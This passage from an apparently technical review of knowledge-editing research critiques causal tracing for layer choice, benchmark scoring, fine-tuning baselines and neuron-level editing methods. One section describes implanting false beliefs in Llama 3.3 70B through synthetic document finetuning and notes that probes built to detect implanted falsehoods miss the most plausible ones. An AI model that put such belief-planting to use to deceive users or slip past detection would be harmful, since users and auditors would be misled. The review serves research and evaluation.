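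The finding is more relevant to two other passages, one in the introduction and one in an appendix, where Fang and colleagues present causal tracing as the first step of editing. In the appendix, they write that it can pinpoint "the targets for editing". They don't mention in either passage that anyone had tested whether tracing does this well. A reader could learn of the dispute only from the reference list, where the title of Hase and colleagues' paper refers to "surprising differences" between localization and editing.

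The omission has little effect on the main comparison. AlphaEdit is MEMIT with a different update formula, and a better formula can raise the scores whatever the reason for choosing the layers. The omission matters more in the additional tests on Gemma and phi-1.5, because the implementation details list layers only for GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA3. AlphaEdit's efficacy was 70.79% in phi-1.5, but above 94% in LLaMA3 on both CounterFact and zsRE. A reader who does not know which layers were edited in phi-1.5 cannot tell whether the method works less well in that model or the layers were a poor choice for it.

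AlphaEdit also shows why counting citations is a poor way to measure how far the negative result has spread. A count would include AlphaEdit among the papers that take account of Hase and colleagues and exclude *Moir*, although neither paper reports the result. Someone studying the result's influence would have to read the sentence around each citation and check whether the papers that don't cite it rely on tracing at all, because authors who choose layers by editing score have less reason to discuss it.

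### New traces for new models

*Moir* ran new traces on the models it edited, so it follows the ROME procedure more closely than AlphaEdit does. It started with 100 CounterFact prompts for each of six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. It kept only the prompts for which the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by more than 0.01, which left 41 to 62 per model. It then chose the six adjacent layers with the largest total effect at the last subject token.

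The table gives the tracing effects for the three instruction-tuned models, which are the ones that *Moir* edits.

| Model | Strongest layer | Effect there | Effect at the tenth-strongest layer | Layers edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 12 | 0.308 | 0.177 | 9 to 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 0.338 | 0.094 | 3 to 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 1.115 | 0.697 | 12 to 17 |

*Moir* averages tracing results over many facts to choose one set of layers per model, so Hase and colleagues' result on individual facts does not directly rule out this use of tracing.

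But these traces can't support *Moir*'s inference that the MLP layers in the chosen range are responsible, because *Moir* restored only the whole hidden state at a layer. Meng and colleagues had also restored MLP and attention outputs separately.

*Moir* also describes Qwen3 as having the "sharpest factual concentration". Qwen3's effects are the largest, but they are less concentrated than Llama-3.1's, judging by the tenth-strongest layer, which has 63% of the peak effect in Qwen3 and 28% in Llama-3.1.

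An effect of 1.115 is also odd, because it means that restoring one state brought back more than all of the lost probability. This can happen when the model gives the correct answer little probability to begin with. Suppose the probability is 0.03 in the clean run, 0.01 with noise and 0.04 after restoring a state. The effect is then

$$\frac{0.04 - 0.01}{0.03 - 0.01} = 1.5$$

although the probability rose by only 0.03. Only 41 prompts remained for this model. If *Moir* averages these ratios, as its definition suggests, a single prompt with a ratio of 10 would add about 0.24 to the average.

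In all three models, moving the six-layer range down by one layer changes the sum of the effects by less than 2%. In Llama-3.1, for example, the effects sum to 1.493 at layers 3 to 8 and 1.472 at layers 2 to 7. With so few prompts, the traces support choosing a general region more than a particular set of layers.

The range differs more between the two versions of Qwen3. The same rule gives layers 6 to 11 in the base model and layers 12 to 17 in the instruction-tuned one. It seems more likely that instruction tuning changed how the model uses the information, or that the measurement is unreliable, than that tuning moved the facts. Tuning would have had to move them if tracing showed where they are stored.

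None of this undermines the main result of *Moir*, because the paper compares two ways of estimating what an edit should preserve and uses the same layers for both. However, it tried several values for other settings, including the weight on old facts in MEMIT and the eigenvalue threshold in AlphaEdit, and relied on tracing to choose the layers. So it is unclear whether the Wikipedia-based estimate would also severely reduce Qwen3's mathematical ability if one edited other layers.

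The new traces made little practical difference for Llama. They led to the choice of layers 3 to 8 in Llama-3.1, and Fang and colleagues had already edited layers 4 to 8 in LLaMA3 without citing a source for that choice. The overlap suggests that tracing would have picked those earlier layers too.

Layer numbers can also change when one paper repeats another's. In a summary of prior work, *Moir* gives a peak near layer 20 for GPT-2 XL and lists layers 17 to 22 as the ones to edit. The averaged trace in the ROME paper peaked at layer 15, and Fang and colleagues give MEMIT's layers as 13 to 17. *Moir* did not edit GPT-2 XL, so this does not affect its results, but someone who took the settings from its summary would edit a range that shares only layer 17 with the one Fang and colleagues give.

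### Traced layers as the basis of a method

Wang and colleagues rely more heavily on tracing because their method is built around the traced layers. They treat a rule as something a model can express as a formula, a description in words and a numerical instance. One of their edits changes the geometric mean of $a$ and $b$ from $\sqrt{ab}$ to $\sqrt{a+b}$. The edited model should then describe the mean as the square root of the sum and give 5 for the numbers 16 and 9.

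Wang and colleagues traced each form separately in four models. In GPT-J, the effects for formulas and descriptions peaked in layers 2 to 4, and those for instances in layers 13 to 15. The two Qwen models peaked similarly, around layers 3 to 5 and 12 to 14. In LLaMA-3-8B the peaks were closer together, around layers 7 to 9 and 15 to 16. The averages come from 1,000 samples per form, made up of 200 prompts repeated five times. Repetition can average out the random noise in the corrupted runs, but it adds no evidence from other rules.

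Wang and colleagues' method, Distributed Multi-Layer Editing (DMLE), extends MEMIT. It writes one shared update for the formula and the description into the early group of layers and a separate update for the instance into the middle group. At least for rules, they reject an assumption behind ROME and MEMIT that editing a single layer or a short run of layers is enough, but they do not question whether tracing finds the right layers to edit.

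They did, however, test their layers against the default range in EasyEdit, an open-source toolkit that implements many editing methods. The table combines this test with ordinary MEMIT's scores from their main experiment. Instance portability measures whether the edited model applies the new rule correctly to numbers, and rule understanding measures whether the edit is consistent across the three forms.

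| Method | Qwen2-7B: instance portability | Qwen2-7B: rule understanding | LLaMA-3-8B: instance portability | LLaMA-3-8B: rule understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, each form edited independently | 39.92% | 19.63% | 26.58% | 12.38% |
| Default layers, separate updates | 50.58% | 82.50% | 35.50% | 42.25% |
| Default layers, one joint update | 51.42% | 84.25% | 37.25% | 43.00% |
| Traced layers, separate updates | 63.92% | 84.88% | 40.42% | 44.25% |
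| Traced layers, shared update for formula and description (DMLE) | 64.58% | 87.63% | 41.21% | 45.88% |

Most of DMLE's improvement over MEMIT in rule understanding does not come from the traced layers. In Qwen2-7B, DMLE scores 68.0 percentage points higher than MEMIT, but separate updates to the default layers already give 62.9 of those points. In LLaMA-3-8B, the figures are 33.5 and 29.9 points. This default-layer variant seems to differ from the MEMIT baseline mainly in applying the updates for all three forms together, whereas the baseline edits each form on its own.

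The choice of layers matters more for instance portability. With separate updates in both cases, the traced layers scored 13.3 points higher than the default ones in Qwen2-7B and 4.9 points higher in LLaMA-3-8B. This direct comparison of editing scores is better evidence for choosing layers by tracing than a successful edit alone.

But the gain could also come from using two separate groups of layers, regardless of which groups they are. Updates to the same matrix can compete. Suppose the formula and the instance have the same key $k$ but need different values, $v_f$ and $v_i$. The least-squares error

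$$\lVert \hat W k - v_f \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat W k - v_i \rVert^2$$

is smallest when $\hat W k = (v_f + v_i)/2$, which is neither of the values we wanted. The real keys are probably similar but not identical, since both prompts name the same rule. Putting the two updates in different layers would reduce this competition even if the model stored the rule somewhere else.

Swapping the two groups would distinguish between these explanations, but the ablation does not include this comparison. If instances were just as easy to edit in the early layers and formulas in the middle ones, the benefit would come from keeping the two kinds of update in separate layers. If the swapped version did worse, the choice of layers would matter for editing.

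### A separate trace for every error

Liu and colleagues use tracing to choose layers separately for each case, which is the use that Hase and colleagues' result most directly calls into question. They edit vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Their method, X-Edit, is meant to correct the model's classification of images it got wrong without making it worse at classifying others.

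For each such image, X-Edit traces the correct label through the MLP layers, using 32 versions of the image with noise added to the patches. It then changes the three layers with the largest effect, using AlphaEdit's projection to protect a set of images that the model already classifies correctly.

Liu and colleagues cite the ROME paper as demonstrating that feed-forward modules mediate factual associations. That claim and Hase and colleagues' negative result both come from experiments on facts in language models, so they may not carry over to medical images. Neither result shows whether the layer with the strongest trace is the best place to correct an image classifier.

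It is also unclear what a recovery would mean when an error is traced in this way. Meng and colleagues traced facts that the model already completed correctly, so restoring a clean state moved the model back toward the right answer. X-Edit traces images that the model gets wrong, so even the clean run favors the wrong label. Suppose noise makes the model less certain of its mistake, and the probability of the correct label rises from 0.10 in the clean run to 0.25. Restoring clean activations may then lower that probability.

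X-Edit nevertheless performs well. On a dermatology dataset it corrected 92 of 93 errors, and accuracy on the test images fell by 1.00 percentage point. Ordinary fine-tuning corrected all 93, but accuracy fell by 4.04 points. Liu and colleagues found that editing more layers corrected more errors but did more damage elsewhere. They did not compare the traced layers with random or fixed ones, so the good results could come mostly from the projection rather than the tracing.

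This matters more here than in most editing papers because Liu and colleagues also present tracing as a source of interpretability. They call the method "explainable" and recommend it for clinical use partly for that reason. Editing an arbitrary layer might correct a diagnosis just as well, but it would then be misleading to tell a clinician that the error originated in that layer.

### Default layers from a toolkit

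Ripa and Davies apply ROME to GPT-2 XL at EasyEdit's default layer, "eliminating the need for causal tracing". They edit at the last token of the phrase that describes the action. Their dataset contains more than 1,200 edits based on four ethical theories. In one example from virtue ethics, the edit changes the judgment of what confessing to a mistake demonstrates from "accountability" to "self-incrimination".

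Skipping tracing is a reasonable practical decision given the results of Hase et al. and Datta et al. Using default settings also makes methods easier to compare across papers.

However, those studies concerned facts, most of them about named people, places and organizations. "Confessing to a mistake" describes an action, and its last token is a common noun that appears in many unrelated phrases. A layer that works for the location of the Space Needle may not work for a judgment about confessing. If ROME scored badly on moral judgments, we could not tell whether such judgments are hard to edit or the default layer is wrong for them.

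Default layer choices can also distort comparisons between methods. In Wang and colleagues' test, separate updates to the default layers of Qwen2-7B scored well below separate updates to its traced layers on instance portability. A new method with carefully chosen layers can therefore look better than an older one partly because the older one uses default layers that don't suit the task.

Trying every layer on a small sample, as Datta and colleagues did with biographies in GPT-2 XL, would help with both problems. A similar sweep on a few dozen moral judgments would show whether the default layer is suitable, and would not require assuming where the model stores them.

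## Whether edits meet an engineering standard

Someone who edits models for practical reasons can ignore the dispute over causal tracing, but the edits have to work in use. A correction should hold when the model writes freely, when a question depends on the fact without naming it, and after thousands of later corrections. The usual scores measure little of this, and evaluations often compare new methods with a poor version of fine-tuning.

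When an editing method does well on one benchmark but fails a harder test, the method may be flawed, or the first benchmark may have been misleading. The assumption that a fact is stored in one place and can be changed on its own may also be wrong.

### Free generation

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets. They used six editing methods to give Llama-2-7b-chat the answers to questions it had got wrong, one edit at a time. Afterwards the model answered 38.5% of the questions correctly on average, compared with about 96% under the usual scoring.

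The methods' scores varied widely around the average. GRACE, which stores edits in a separate memory attached to the model, scored 1.2%, while ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%. The stricter scoring also lowered the average on CounterFact across three models from 96.5% to 55.7%, so the new questions are not the main reason for the drop.

One cause is teacher forcing, in which the evaluator gives the model the correct preceding words before it predicts each word of the answer. Suppose the edited model should say that Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola. If it gets the first name wrong, the evaluator still supplies "Horacio" before testing the surname, and the model gets partial credit for predicting "Coppola". The rewrite accuracy that Datta and colleagues used to compare layers also relies on teacher forcing.

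Yang, Sun and colleagues used 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama-3-8B to isolate each difference in scoring. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning that trains the model on the whole answer.

| Scoring | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual: bare question, teacher forcing, output cut to the length of the correct answer, partial credit | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
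| Instructions precede the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| The model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| Another model judges the whole answer right or wrong | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% |
| The model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

The last step lowers the score the most. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one model answered "April 1st" and then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. The exact score is uncertain, since the same paper reports 69.1% for ROME on this model under realistic scoring with the full set of 10,467 questions, and random sampling alone can't explain the difference.

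Most of this failure counts against the benchmark, which gives the model information that no user could supply. The trouble with stopping after the answer also counts against the methods. ROME's search for a new value rewards a high probability for the answer and ignores what comes after it. An editor could perhaps reduce the problem by including the end of the sentence in the target. None of this is evidence about where the model stores facts.

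### Negation and true-or-false questions

CounterFact tests whether the new answer spreads to other subjects, but it has no prompts about the edited subject for which the new answer would be wrong. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, added such prompts. For example, after an edit that changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, they gave the model the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" and checked whether it still produced "English".

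They also turned each edited fact into a statement and asked the model whether it was true. This score excludes statements the model accepted both before and after the edit. The experiments covered nine locate-then-edit methods, with 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The table gives the results for AlphaEdit in Llama-3-8B.

| Dataset | New answer after "is" | New answer after "is not" | Judges the new fact true |
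|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% | 76.5% |
| zsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% | 70.9% |
| WikiCounterfact | 65.4% | 4.2% | 65.8% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% | 33.5% |

Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that editing relies on shortcuts that tie the subject to the new word regardless of what the sentence means. They compare this to adversarial attacks, in which a small, meaningless change to an image makes a classifier mislabel it.

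Their claim that every method collapses on every dataset is too strong. On WikiCounterfact, no method made Llama-3-8B produce the new answer after "is not" more than 8.2% of the time. The negation test also lacks an unedited model for comparison, so we don't know how often Llama-3-8B completed the negated sentence with "French" before any edit. If it often did, the edits are not responsible for all of the failure.

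The true-or-false results are mixed. A bare link from "Darrieux" to "English" should not by itself make the model answer "True", yet Llama-3-8B did so for about three quarters of AlphaEdit's CounterFact edits. For Qwen2.5-7B the figure was only 31.2%, although the model gave the new answer directly in 86.0% of cases.

ROME's design makes errors with negation likely. It edits at the last token of the subject's name, before the model has read "is" or "is not", so it adds the same vector in both cases. But for facts learned in training, too, the model's processing at that token can't depend on later words, so any model that handles negation correctly must do so at later tokens. The failure therefore does not show that the subject token is the wrong place to edit. A more direct explanation is that the search for the new value rewards "English" and never penalizes it after "not". This counts against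 the methods and against a benchmark that could not reveal the problem.

### Facts that follow from the edited one

A model that has learned a new fact should use it even when answering questions that don't mention it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested this in *Believe It or Not* (2025) with 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the edited model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens, and estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, which depends on how hot its ovens run. They also had another model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

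They compared AlphaEdit with a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that here presents the claim as true, and with synthetic document finetuning (SDF). In SDF, another model writes thousands of texts that take the claim for granted, such as news articles and textbook passages, and the edited model trains on them.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a claim without the rest. With the system prompt, the model used the claim but often gave it up when challenged. With SDF, the model generally used the claim in related tasks and defended it in argument, except when the claim contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text.

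Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activations. Ordinary probes classified most SDF claims as true. Stricter probes, trained on a smaller model to pick out implanted falsehoods, still detected most of the SDF claims but missed the most plausible ones.

The comparison arguably favors SDF, because each claim came as a description several paragraphs long, whereas AlphaEdit takes a subject, a relation and an object. Slocum and colleagues had to split each description into single-sentence facts. Short sentences lost the context that connected them, and longer ones put unrelated information into the vectors that AlphaEdit uses as keys. The researchers tried several formats, and giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each fact brought no consistent gain. The result is therefore strong evidence against AlphaEdit for complex claims,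 but weaker evidence against it for single facts such as a building's location.

Another experiment suggests why the usual scores miss this. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training texts at 40,000 and varied their diversity. Training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on diverse documents on direct questions, but much worse on questions about consequences. A benchmark made of direct questions and paraphrases cannot detect this difference.

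The comparison provides little evidence about where facts are stored, because SDF differs from AlphaEdit in its training data as well as in the weights it changes. SDF can implant claims with small weight changes. It still worked well when Slocum and colleagues restricted it to rank-one adapters, which are small trainable additions to the weight matrices, and trained for ten passes through the documents. ROME's change also has rank one, but it is confined to a single matrix.

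SDF costs far more than a weight edit. Writing 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each cost about $80 per claim, so 10,000 claims would cost about $800,000 before any training. The more plausible claims needed only about 10,000 documents, which would cost about $20 per claim. SDF also made the model bring up the implanted topic in loosely related answers. Adding ordinary web text and a special prefix to the training documents reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

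### Long sequences and well-tuned fine-tuning

Yang, Sun and colleagues also made 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another. ROME's success rate under realistic scoring fell to 0.1% in all three models, and MEMIT's was at most 0.2%. Even under the usual scoring, ROME reached at most 11.4% and MEMIT at most 5.8%. MEMIT did better when it inserted all the facts in one batch, but no tested method exceeded 30% at any batch size for 1,000 edits in Llama-3-8B.

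The collapse is evidence against these methods, since they also fail on the lenient benchmark. The best performer was FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, which averaged 40.5% over the three models even though editing papers had long treated fine-tuning as a weak baseline. A year earlier, *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) had reported that lightly modified fine-tuning matched or beat specialized editors when inserting many facts at once.

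In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) traced much of fine-tuning's bad reputation as an editing method to the order of training. Editing papers usually trained on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved on for good, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole set of facts several times. Switching to that order raised FT-M's success rate from 75.3% to 99.7% on 1,000 zsRE facts in LLaMA-3-8B. Training on several facts at a time then reduced the damage to the model's other abilities.

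Another common baseline, FT-L, stayed at 0% in this test with either order. It trains only on the last token of the answer, so beating it shows little about how a new method compares with fine-tuning.

Yang, Tang and colleagues' method, LocFT-BF, combines the ordinary training order with a tuned choice of layer. The table gives results after 3,000 zsRE edits. Success is the share of edited facts that the model reproduces correctly in free generation, and ability is the model's average score on five general tests.

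| | LLaMA3-8B: success | Ability | Mistral-7B: success | Ability | Qwen2.5-7B: success | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 57.3% | – | 44.8% | – | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 25.7% | 24.3% | 18.1% | 39.6% | 47.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 54.7% | 3.3% | 15.1% | 2.7% | 16.3% |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 57.0% | 98.9% | 42.7% | 98.9% | 59.1% |

AlphaEdit largely preserved LLaMA3, where its gains had been largest, but ruined the other two models. Its near-zero score in Qwen2.5 may depend on the settings, because Liu, Xu and colleagues measured 82.4% on zsRE in the same model after 2,000 edits in batches of 100. Even so, a method that needs careful tuning for each model is less useful in practice than its benchmark scores suggest.

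The comparison with LocFT-BF is also uneven. AlphaEdit adds each new batch of facts without training again on the old ones, whereas LocFT-BF keeps all the facts and trains on them repeatedly. Yang, Tang and colleagues propose adding each new fact to the stored set and fine-tuning again.

How much this matters depends on how often updates arrive. LocFT-BF took 0.27 seconds per edit in LLaMA3 and AlphaEdit 12.31 seconds. Suppose retraining time grows in proportion to the number of stored facts. If 3,000 facts arrived singly and each triggered a full retraining, LocFT-BF would need

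$$0.27 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 3000) \approx 1.2 \text{ million seconds},$$

or about 14 days, against about 10 hours for AlphaEdit. If the facts arrived in 30 batches of 100, LocFT-BF would need only about 3.5 hours. Fine-tuning is therefore the better choice unless each correction has to take effect at once.

With that condition, LocFT-BF passes the test of scale. After 100,000 zsRE edits, Qwen2.5-72B produced 99.8% of the new facts correctly, and its general ability score fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%. It answered 57.6% of the reworded questions correctly. Generalization was lower on CounterFact in Qwen2.5-7B, at 11.8% compared with 40.9% for MEMIT. However, that test puts irrelevant text before the prompt, and MEMIT trains for such noise. Yang, Tang and colleagues report that LocFT-BF outperformed MEMIT when they added similar noise to its training data. These tests share several authors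 with *The Mirage of Model Editing* and use its scoring rules, so an independent replication would be valuable. They also don't establish whether the model can use the new facts as it used the claims implanted by SDF.

To choose where to train, Yang, Tang and colleagues compared five choices of component in every layer, or 160 places in LLaMA3-8B. Training in nearly any of these places, including attention layers, gave almost perfect success on the edited prompts. Training early layers gave the best results on reworded prompts, while training later layers best preserved general ability. For LLaMA3-8B they chose an MLP matrix in layer 22, far from layers 4 to 8, where AlphaEdit makes its changes.

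These results are evidence against the idea that a fact can be edited in only one place, but like ROME's successes, they don't show where the old facts are stored. Limiting the change to a small part of the model still helped. Training several layers or the whole model worked poorly and damaged other abilities.

### Why edits damage related knowledge

In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation of why methods such as ROME and MEMIT damage models. They trained a two-layer transformer on an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in three rings, each with its own random order. Each fact states which entity lies one to four places before or after another in a given ring. The model recalled 94% to 99% of these facts, depending on the ring, and its internal representations of the entities also formed a ring.

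They then used ROME to correct facts that the model had learned wrongly. Average recall fell by about 22 percentage points, even though a correction should make the model's knowledge more consistent. Recall fell by roughly as much in the two rings that the edit did not concern.

False edits did more damage the further they moved an entity. In a ring whose facts ROME was supposed to preserve, recall fell by 1.9 points when the false answer was one place from the true one and by 66.7 points when it was two places away.

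To measure the change inside the model, Nishi and colleagues recorded the distance between the internal vectors of every pair of entities. With $D_\varnothing$ for the table of distances before the edit and $D_*$ for the table afterwards, the distortion is

$$R = \frac{\lVert D_* - D_\varnothing \rVert}{\lVert D_\varnothing \rVert}$$

The distortion measure $R$ is zero if all the distances stay the same. Among the corrective edits, $R$ accounted for 90.5% of the variance in lost accuracy. Nishi and colleagues call the distortion representation shattering. In their account, the model stores facts in shared, overlapping form, so an edit that moves one entity's representation also disturbs others.

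They found a similar pattern in Llama 3, whose representations of the months form a ring. They used MEMIT to insert false statements about which month follows another. The ring became more distorted the further the false answers were from the true ones, and the model's score on a reasoning benchmark declined.

Part of this damage may come from the requested edits themselves. An edit that places August eight months after January cannot both leave the other facts about months unchanged and keep the calendar consistent. The corrective edits avoid this problem, so they are better evidence.

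A strong correlation also does not show that distortion causes the errors. An oversized change to the weights could increase both, and moving an entity further may require a larger change. Comparing ROME's edits with random weight changes of the same size would help distinguish these explanations. Nishi and colleagues say their evidence for a causal link is not formal proof.

If they are right, the damage is evidence against each fact having its own location, but not against facts being stored in MLP layers, which they accept. Large-scale editing may still be possible when facts share storage, since LocFT-BF wrote 100,000 facts into one matrix with little loss of general ability. But its ability tests covered tasks such as mathematics and translation, and a model could pass them even if its knowledge about the edited subjects had become inconsistent.

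## Whether knowledge of mechanism has improved editing

A good theory of how a model recalls facts could lead researchers to edits that nobody would find by tuning settings, and several papers since 2024 report improvements of this kind. A researcher who can try every layer does not need a theory to choose one.

A finding about how a model works can inspire an editing method that would still work if the finding were false. AlphaEdit's projection, for example, grew out of the view of MLP layers as memories but does not depend on it. To test whether a method depends on a finding about location, the control is again a well-tuned edit at random layers or at layers chosen by a sweep. If the edit works as well there, the method does not depend on the finding. Few of the papers discussed here ran such a control.

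### Editing where the model looks up a fact

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case that the right kind of localization does help. It distinguishes two ways to choose which weights to change. Output tracing ranks the parts of a model by their effect on the final answer, as causal tracing does. Fact lookup selects the MLP layers that supply the fact to later parts of the model.

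Suppose a model recalls that an athlete plays basketball. According to Guo and colleagues, who draw on earlier work, early MLP layers add the sport to the residual stream at the athlete's name, and later components extract it and format it for the prompt. Output tracing tends to select the later components because they have a large effect on the answer. But if an edit changes only those, the early layers still supply "basketball", and the model may retrieve it through other components when a question has a different format.

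To find the lookup layers for 1,567 athletes in three sports, Guo and colleagues trained probes to predict the sport from the activations at each layer. They chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly: 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B, and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The answers in CounterFact are too varied for such probes, so there they used path patching, which changes the signal on a single route between two components. They identified the components that affect the answer directly, and then the MLP layers that affect it through those components.

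They then fine-tuned only the selected weights. The table gives the accuracy that remained after they trained models to forget the sport of every basketball player, so lower scores are better.

| Weights trained | Original prompt | Multiple-choice question |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Chosen by attribution patching, a fast approximation of causal tracing | 0.0% | 76.7% |
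| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% |

On multiple-choice questions, training the components identified by fact lookup works better than training those identified by causal tracing by 74 percentage points, but better than training the whole model by less than 9. The gap between the two localization methods is therefore mostly due to the poor results of causal tracing. Random components are not a useful control here, because training them failed to remove the facts even on the original prompt.

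Editing the fact-lookup layers had a clearer advantage when Guo and colleagues edited models to associate 16 or 64 athletes with a new sport. On multiple-choice questions, these models chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than models edited using causal tracing or no localization. They also did better than models edited at randomly chosen MLP layers, the most relevant control in the paper.

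This control has a weakness, however, because Guo and colleagues trained the random layers at the learning rate that suited the lookup layers, and the best rate depended strongly on which weights they trained. They also did not run a layer sweep, so it is unclear whether another block of early layers would have worked as well. Yang, Tang and colleagues compared training locations in LLaMA3-8B and also found that early layers gave the best results on reworded prompts, without relying on an account of fact lookup.

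Guo and colleagues also tested whether the old facts were gone or only hidden. They retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. After edits guided by causal tracing, the models recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. But in an appendix they describe the whole-model, all-MLP and random baselines as "competitive" on this test.

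These results are weaker evidence against ROME's choice of layers than they appear. In Gemma-7B, the causal traces in *Mechanistic Unlearning* pointed to late MLP layers, whereas Meng and colleagues chose the earlier peak at the last subject token. In Llama-3-8B, the lookup layers for sports include layers 4 to 8, which AlphaEdit changes. Locating fact lookup and tracing at the subject can therefore identify much the same layers.

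### Editing at the relation instead of the subject

ROME makes its edit at the subject's name, before the model has processed the relation in the prompt. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can change the model's answers about other facts involving the subject. After a ROME edit changed Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese, GPT-2 XL gave Shanghai Shenhua as his club.

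They repeated causal tracing with the noise on the relation's words instead of the subject's. The effect was strongest at the last relation token, which was also the last token of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, words that fit the relation (such as country names for citizenship) accumulated in the states at that token until about layer 36 of 48. Their method, RETS, therefore edits layer 36 at the last relation token.

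At that token, prompts about other subjects with the same relation have similar keys, so a plain ROME edit would affect them too. RETS collects some of these keys as the columns of a matrix $K_r$ and adds them to the old keys in ROME's formula:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,\big((C + K_rK_r^T)^{-1}k_*\big)^T$$

The factor $\Lambda$ changes so that the new key still returns exactly the new value. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where $C$ is the identity and the new key is $(1,1)$, the ROME edit gave the key $(1,0)$ half the change intended for the new key. If $(1,0)$ is the only column of $K_r$, its share falls to a third.

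The table compares the two methods on CounterFact, to which Liu, Liu and colleagues added questions about other relations of the same subject. The average includes efficacy, which was at least 98.3% throughout.

| Model | Method | Reworded prompts | Other subjects, same relation | Same subject, other relations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 96.4% | 76.0% | 41.1% | 78.4% |
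| GPT-2 XL | RETS | 71.5% | 68.6% | 78.5% | 79.7% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.0% | 79.4% | 48.5% | 81.7% |
| GPT-J | RETS | 74.2% | 65.5% | 83.3% | 80.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | ROME | 93.4% | 77.4% | 53.6% | 81.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | RETS | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.1% | 82.1% |

RETS fixes much of the problem it was designed for but loses about as much elsewhere, mainly on reworded prompts. Without the added keys, the score for other subjects in GPT-2 XL falls from 68.6% to 35.1%.

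Liu, Liu and colleagues ran a layer sweep on 50 prompts. The scores fluctuated in the earlier layers and became stable from the middle-to-late layers onward, which they interpret as support for their account of recall. One would expect the same pattern if the edit only has to come after attention has brought the subject's information to the last token. RETS requires only that the state at that token depend on both the subject and the relation, which follows from the model processing text from left to right. The method does not rely on the further claim that the model extracts its answer from a set of relation words collected there.

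Tracing the relation does not always lead to the same depth either. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) used its own relation traces to choose the fifth MLP layer.

### Choosing individual neurons

*Precise Localization of Memories*, an anonymous submission to the ICLR 2025 conference, addresses the same problem with a finer search. It takes Hase and colleagues' negative result as a reason to look for a better way of locating facts. Its method, FiNE, scores each MLP neuron by how strongly it pushes the model toward the old answer. For neuron $i$ and answer token $t$, the score is

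$$c_i = q_i\,(W_uW_{proj})_{t,i}$$

Here $q_i$ is the neuron's activation at the end of the prompt, and $W_u$ is the matrix that converts the model's final state into scores for possible next tokens. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the score for "India", its contribution is 1. FiNE selects about 20 neurons per fact from all but the last few layers and learns a vector to add to each neuron's output weights.

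This paper repeats the edits with randomly selected neurons and also removes the localization step from ROME. Most other papers lack this kind of control. The table shows the results for LLaMA-3-8B on WikiCounterfact.

| Method | Edited prompt | Other names for the subject | Other facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.4% | 74.6% | 41.9% |
| ROME without localization | 96.1% | 72.6% | 55.7% |
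| FiNE | 100.0% | 89.6% | 90.5% |
| FiNE with random neurons | 100.0% | 79.0% | 84.1% |

ROME works almost as well here without its localization step, and it preserves other facts better. Choosing the right neurons does help FiNE, mostly when a prompt uses another name for the subject. But FiNE's largest gain over ROME is 48.6 points, on other facts about the subject, and it keeps 42.2 of those points with randomly chosen neurons. The gain may come from the smaller edit, since FiNE changes about 81,000 weights in this model and ROME changes about 59 million.

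In GPT-J the choice of neurons mattered more. With random neurons, success on the edited prompts fell from 99.8% to 85.6%, and accuracy with other names fell from 90.6% to 60.8%, below ROME's 74.1%. This is good evidence that FiNE's scores identify useful places to edit. It does not show that the neurons store the fact, because neurons that already push toward particular words may be easier to redirect toward new ones.

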